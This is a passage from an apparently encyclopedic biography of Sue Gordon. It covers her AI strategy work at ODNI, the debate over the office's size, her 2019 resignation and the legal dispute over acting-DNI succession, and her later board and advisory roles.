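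Gordon gave much the same diagnosis in an interview with The Cipher Brief, which her remarks about North Korea date to late 2018 or early 2019. She said that private companies were not assuring their algorithms to the standard national security required, and that most of their AI worked in one domain, such as computer vision, while she needed systems that found patterns across several. The vocabulary also suggests an NGA influence. Cardillo had appointed a director of "Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Augmentation" in June 2017, and Gordon used the same three words at her hearing the next month. She probably brought the approach with her to ODNI and sponsored the strategy there, while specialists did the detailed work. The strategy came out only seven months before she left office, so her term is much better evidence of her goals for AI than of the agencies' results.

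### The argument over ODNI's size

Complaints about ODNI predated the Trump administration and also came from Congress. Before the hearing, the committee asked Gordon whether the office added enough value to justify its "large staff and budget". She answered that most of its employees worked in mission centres, such as those for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, and that the law required many of the office's functions. She explained why ODNI had those centres but not why they needed so many people, a question she left to the review. Burr worried about duplication. He said the government had created analysts everywhere after 2001, and he could see the agencies starting to do the same with big data. Gordon took this as an argument for ODNI, since somebody had to coordinate the spending.

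She defended the office again in December 2024, when the moderator of a public talk asked her about proposals to cut it. According to Hofrichter, she said that nobody in government thinks the government should be as sprawling as it is. She called the DNI's position the weakest in legal terms, although in 2017 she had told the senators that it needed no stronger powers. But without the office, she argued, "we would never have integrated domestic intelligence agencies in a meaningful way". Once adversaries could operate digitally inside the United States, where the foreign intelligence agencies could not follow them, the government needed a way to join foreign and domestic work.

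This is a good argument for having a coordinator, but it is little help in deciding how big the coordinator's office should be. In August 2025 another DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, announced an overhaul called "ODNI 2.0". Its stated purpose, in ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025), was to return the office to "its core mission of intelligence integration and oversight".

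## The 2019 resignation and later board, advisory and commission work

Gordon resigned 11 days after her boss, Dan Coats. He submitted his resignation on 28 July 2019, to take effect on 15 August, according to ODNI's *DNI Daniel R. Coats Resignation Letter* (2019). Trump announced it on Twitter the same day and said he would nominate John Ratcliffe, a Republican congressman from Texas, as the next DNI. He also said he would name an acting director shortly. This suggested that he might pass over Gordon, because by law the PDDNI acts as DNI when the post is vacant.

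Ratcliffe withdrew on 2 August after criticism of his qualifications and lack of intelligence experience, according to Associated Press' *Trump says deputy director of national intelligence is stepping down* (2019). Gordon submitted her resignation on 8 August. That evening, Trump named Joseph Maguire, a retired vice admiral who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, as acting DNI. Coats and Gordon both left on 15 August.

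### Why she left

The best evidence of why Gordon resigned is her formal letter, which ODNI (2019) published the same day. She said she would resign "As you ask a new leadership team to take the helm" and gave no other reason. She thanked Trump for the opportunity to serve and said she would then retire from federal service, according to the text in Intelligence Community News' *Susan Gordon resigns as PDDNI* (2019).

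She was blunter in a handwritten note to Trump, calling her resignation "an act of respect & patriotism, not preference" and adding, "You should have your team." FCW's *Sue Gordon resigns as ODNI deputy* (2019) reported that someone sent the note to White House reporters, but CNN reported that the White House released it. The note is almost certainly genuine, since NPR quoted it a year later in an article based on a long interview with her. The letter and the note show that Gordon did not want to leave and believed that Trump wanted someone else.

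Trump's public praise is much weaker evidence. On 2 August he told reporters that he liked Gordon "very much" and might make her acting director, according to Bloomberg's *Deputy DNI Sue Gordon to Resign With Boss Dan Coats* (Jacobs, 2019). On 8 August he called her "a great professional", and that evening he named Maguire acting director. Before her departure became news, the White House had asked ODNI for a list of senior officials who had been there for 90 days or more, according to The Daily Beast's *Deputy Intel Chief Sue Gordon Is Out After Trump Snub*. Ninety days of service is one of the legal tests for an acting official, so the White House was probably looking for an alternative to Gordon before she resigned.

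The reports from unnamed officials are harder to assess. In CNN's *Top intel official interrupted meeting to urge his deputy to resign*, sources said that Coats interrupted a meeting Gordon was holding on election security and asked for her resignation letter. CNN could not establish what else they said, or who, if anyone, had told Coats to ask. The broader claim that Trump had rejected her is better supported. Sources told ABC News that Gordon had learned she would not be acting director, according to ABC7 News' *Deputy Director of National Intelligence Sue Gordon leaving her role* (2019), and she later said the same.

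Reporters also disagreed about whom she saw that day. Jacobs tweeted that Gordon decided to leave after meeting Trump in the Oval Office, and Bloomberg's *Trump Says Deputy Intelligence Director to Resign With Coats* ran under the words "Out After Trump Meeting." But The Washington Times (2019) reported that sources told Jonathan Swan of Axios she "was never in the Oval" and had dropped off a letter Trump was not expecting. Maggie Haberman of The New York Times reported that Gordon met Vice President Mike Pence and left the letter. CNN's sources also said she gave it to Pence, and that some West Wing officials were confused because it was addressed to Trump.

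The Pence version is more likely. Haberman and CNN both reported it, and Swan's sources also denied the meeting with Trump. FedScoop's *Sue Gordon resigning from ODNI* repeated the Oval Office version but credited it to Bloomberg, so it does not count as a second report. The version of the Bloomberg story that Fortune republished that evening does not mention a meeting.

### The Brennan allegation

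Jacobs reported that several of Trump's allies outside the White House had urged him to remove Gordon because they thought she was too close to John Brennan. Brennan had run the CIA under President Obama and become one of Trump's harshest critics. Officials told CNN that Trump himself believed Gordon was too close to Brennan, and even to Coats.

The allegation became public during an argument over who should succeed Coats. Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said the law required Gordon to take over from him. Donald Trump Jr. replied on 2 August that if Schiff wanted her, the rumours about her being "besties with Brennan" must be true. In a response quoted by the Washington Examiner (2019), Brennan said he had worked very closely with her, as he had with thousands of other intelligence officers, and that if this disqualified her, it would disqualify them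 too.

Gordon worked directly for Brennan as his senior adviser on cyber for about a year before she moved to the NGA. Insiders told The Cipher Brief that the two had very different personalities and styles. David Petraeus, Brennan's predecessor, had picked her to run the Directorate of Support. None of the reports contains evidence that she shared Brennan's politics or acted on his behalf. The allegation matters mainly as a probable reason for Trump's decision.

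### Her own account

Gordon said little in public for a year. In August 2020 she gave NPR her first radio interview since resigning. In *After Quitting Last Year, Senior U.S. Intelligence Official Now Talks* (2020), she said Trump was "wrong" to conclude that she was unsuited to the top job, and that she did not "totally understand" why he had. But she accepted his right to act on that conclusion, because by taking a political appointment she had stopped being a civil servant and "served at the pleasure" of the president. She said that as the child of a naval officer, you answer with "a cheery 'Aye, Aye'" and offer your resignation.

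In NPR's *Sue Gordon Discusses Her Decades-Long Intelligence Career, 1 Year After Quitting* (2020), Gordon called the loss "Devastating in the moment" and her career "a 40-year love affair". She was more measured about Trump than many of her supporters had been. She said he wanted the agencies to say different things and pressed them harder and more publicly than earlier presidents had, but that every president she briefed had found some intelligence inconvenient. Trump could give "rapt attention" to an expert briefing on a single subject, she said, while an ordinary day's briefing was closer to "stream of consciousness". She thought Coats left because Trump had gradually concluded that Coats was not doing the job the way he wanted, rather than because of any one dispute.

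This is the best source for how Gordon understood her resignation, but it can't establish Trump's reasons, which she said she did not fully know. It also doesn't explain Coats's part in the timing.

### Who becomes acting DNI

Under the 2004 law that created ODNI, the principal deputy "shall act for, and exercise the powers of," the DNI while the DNI's post is vacant.

For most Senate-confirmed posts, however, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 gives the president more choice. The top deputy steps in by default, but the president may instead choose anyone who already holds a Senate-confirmed post anywhere in the executive branch, or a senior official who has worked in the same agency for at least 90 days of the previous year. Maguire held a Senate-confirmed post, so the question was whether Trump could use the Vacancies Act to appoint him while Gordon was still the principal deputy.

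Chesney (2019), in *Who Will Be the Acting Director of National Intelligence*, argued the day after Coats resigned that the president could not pass over Gordon, the principal deputy, when filling the post temporarily. Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, pointed out that the word "shall" in the 2004 law is compulsory, and that the law is both newer than the Vacancies Act and specific to this post. He also relied on a provision that lets the president choose acting officials from across the Intelligence Community for other ODNI vacancies, but not for DNI. Chesney thought it unlikely that Congress wanted to give the president more choice for the junior posts than for the most important one. He argued that the more natural explanation was that Congress considered the DNI's succession already settled.

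The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, disagreed. It set out its reasoning that November in *Designating an Acting Director of National Intelligence* (2019). The Vacancies Act is "the exclusive means" of appointing acting officials unless another statute expressly names someone. The office read this to mean that when another statute does, the president can still use the Vacancies Act, but it is no longer the only method. The office had applied the same reasoning to other posts since 2003, and every court that had considered the question had agreed.

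The office also drew the opposite conclusion from the provision Chesney cited. Congress had excluded the DNI only from the enlarged pool of candidates, which implied that the ordinary pool still applied. Congress added this language in 2012, so it is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2004. Congress had also shown that it could rule out the Vacancies Act explicitly, by writing that certain succession rules for the Department of Homeland Security applied "notwithstanding" the act.

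Chesney's is the more natural reading of the 2004 law taken alone, but the Office of Legal Counsel would probably have won in court. A federal district court had already accepted the office's approach for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose statute also says "shall" and is newer than the Vacancies Act. Chesney replied that the bureau's statute had nothing like the provision on ODNI vacancies. That difference is real, but it depends on a disputed reading of the provision.

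The 2004 law names only the principal deputy to act as director, and Gordon's resignation left that post empty from 15 August 2019. The Office of Legal Counsel said that even an acting principal deputy could not have moved up, because the law requires someone who actually holds the deputy's post. The succession therefore followed an order that Obama had issued in 2013. Beth Sanner, the ODNI deputy for mission integration, was first on its list, and Chesney had expected her to take over if Gordon left. But she was on loan from another agency and had no separate appointment at ODNI, so she was not eligible. Maguire was next and became acting director. The law barred him from running the counterterrorism centre at the same time, so his deputy there, Russell Travers, took over the centre.

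The dispute returned on 2 June 2026, when Trump announced that Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, would be acting DNI even though Aaron Lukas was the principal deputy. *Pulte’s Appointment Shows Flaws in the Vacancies Act* (Berry, 2026) gave both readings of the law and cited the 2019 opinion as support for the president's power to pass over the principal deputy.

### Was she ever acting DNI?

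Gordon almost certainly never served as acting DNI, although some lists include her as acting director for a single day, 15 August 2019. Her resignation took effect on the same date as Coats's, and the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that because the two posts became vacant at the same time, "no one automatically became the Acting DNI" under either law. Maguire took over through the order of succession.

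Gordon could have been acting DNI only if Coats left office some hours before she did. Her letter gave only a date, so nobody can rule this out from the letter alone, but the government's own legal account describes the departures as simultaneous. Her biographies from Duke, MITRE and Harvard don't mention a day as acting DNI either, although it would have been the highest post of her career.

### Should she have resigned?

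The argument for resigning is that a president is entitled to choose his own senior officials. The Cipher Brief accepted this even in an article otherwise very sympathetic to Gordon, and she wrote much the same in her note. Both the DNI and the principal deputy are political appointees. An acting DNI whom the president did not trust might also have struggled to keep him informed, which is the central part of the job.

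Critics objected more to Trump's reasons than to his right to choose. In *SSCI Vice Chair Mark R. Warner on Sue Gordon* (2019), issued by the senator's office, Warner accused Trump of putting his "political ego" ahead of national security by pushing out two dedicated public servants in as many weeks. Trump had given the critics some support on 30 July, when he said that the intelligence agencies had "run amok" and that he needed someone strong to "rein it in". Maguire was a less obvious loyalist. One official told CNN that people in the intelligence agencies respected him and did not see him as overly partisan.

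The Bulwark's *Sue Gordon Should Have Made Trump Fire Her* argued that Gordon had made it too easy for Trump by resigning. If she had refused to go and he had fired her, it was unclear whether the Vacancies Act would have let him appoint an acting replacement, because the act covers an official who "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to serve. If he hadn't fired her, she could have served as acting DNI for a while and resigned later, when it would have had more effect.

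The second half of this argument is weaker than it looks because the Office of Legal Counsel held that Trump could pass over a principal deputy who was still in office. If Gordon had stayed, she might have gained only a legal fight that she would probably have lost, though it might still have forced the White House to defend its choice in public. The Bulwark also expected Trump to nominate Devin Nunes, a Republican congressman, because it thought the Senate would not confirm Ratcliffe. But Richard Grenell replaced Maguire as acting DNI, and by August 2020 Ratcliffe had the job.

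### Work since 2019

Gordon went on to teach, consult and serve on company boards. In November 2020, The New York Times listed her as a contender for DNI or CIA director under Joe Biden, who chose other people for both jobs.

It is hard to tell which of her later posts Gordon still holds. MITRE's biography of her has the longest list, but it dates only her seat on MITRE's own board. The biography is recent enough to mention a 2024 award, yet it still calls her a fellow at Duke and Harvard. The Duke fellowship was for one year from August 2020, and Harvard now lists her as a former fellow. Other entries on the list could also be out of date.

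| Post | Known dates | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubenstein Fellow, Duke | One year from August 2020 | Ended |
| Senior Fellow, Intelligence Project, Harvard's Belfer Center | Not given | Ended |
| Senior Advisor, same project | Not given | Probably current |
| Board of MITRE, now vice chair | Since 2021 | Probably current |
| Boards of CACI International, BlackSky and Avantus Federal | Not given | Unconfirmed |
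| Consultant to Microsoft | By August 2020 | Unconfirmed |
| Pallas Advisors | By 2020 | Unconfirmed |
| Senior advisor to Primer, Rebellion Defense, ColdQuanta and the Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation | Not given | Unconfirmed |
| Defense Innovation Board | Not given | Unconfirmed |
| Partner, Gordon Ventures | Not given | Unconfirmed |

At Duke, Gordon was to teach courses on national security and public leadership, mentor students and work with the athletics department, according to Duke University's *National Security Expert Sue Gordon Named Rubenstein Fellow at Duke*. The head of the Intelligence Project at Harvard's Belfer Center said Gordon would work on how intelligence agencies should change to meet new national security challenges.

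Most of the companies sell to the government or work on technology with national security uses. CACI and Avantus are contractors, and BlackSky sells satellite imagery. Primer and Rebellion Defense make software, and ColdQuanta works on quantum technology. The Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation, by contrast, funds charities. Pallas Advisors is a Washington consultancy. Duke called her a board member there in 2020, while MITRE calls her a senior advisor. She told NPR that her work for Microsoft was part of an effort to share what she had learned with companies and citizens, because they now make many of the decisions that affect national security.

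Her clearest government role since 2019 is on the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Defense Department on technology. *The Hon. Susan M. Gordon*, an undated Cipher Brief profile, lists her as a member and as a partner at Gordon Ventures. MITRE says she takes part in government advisory boards on national security and intelligence, but does not name them.

She has also continued to comment on election security, the subject of the meeting that Coats reportedly interrupted. In August 2020, ODNI published an assessment of foreign interference that listed China before Russia and Iran. Gordon told NPR she would probably have put Russia first because of its interests, capabilities and past actions. She would not say that the assessment had "muddied the waters", and said she was more worried that Americans would stop believing their votes counted. PBS News Hour interviewed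 her again, apparently in July 2026, after Trump gave a speech on what he described as newly revealed intelligence about the 2020 election.
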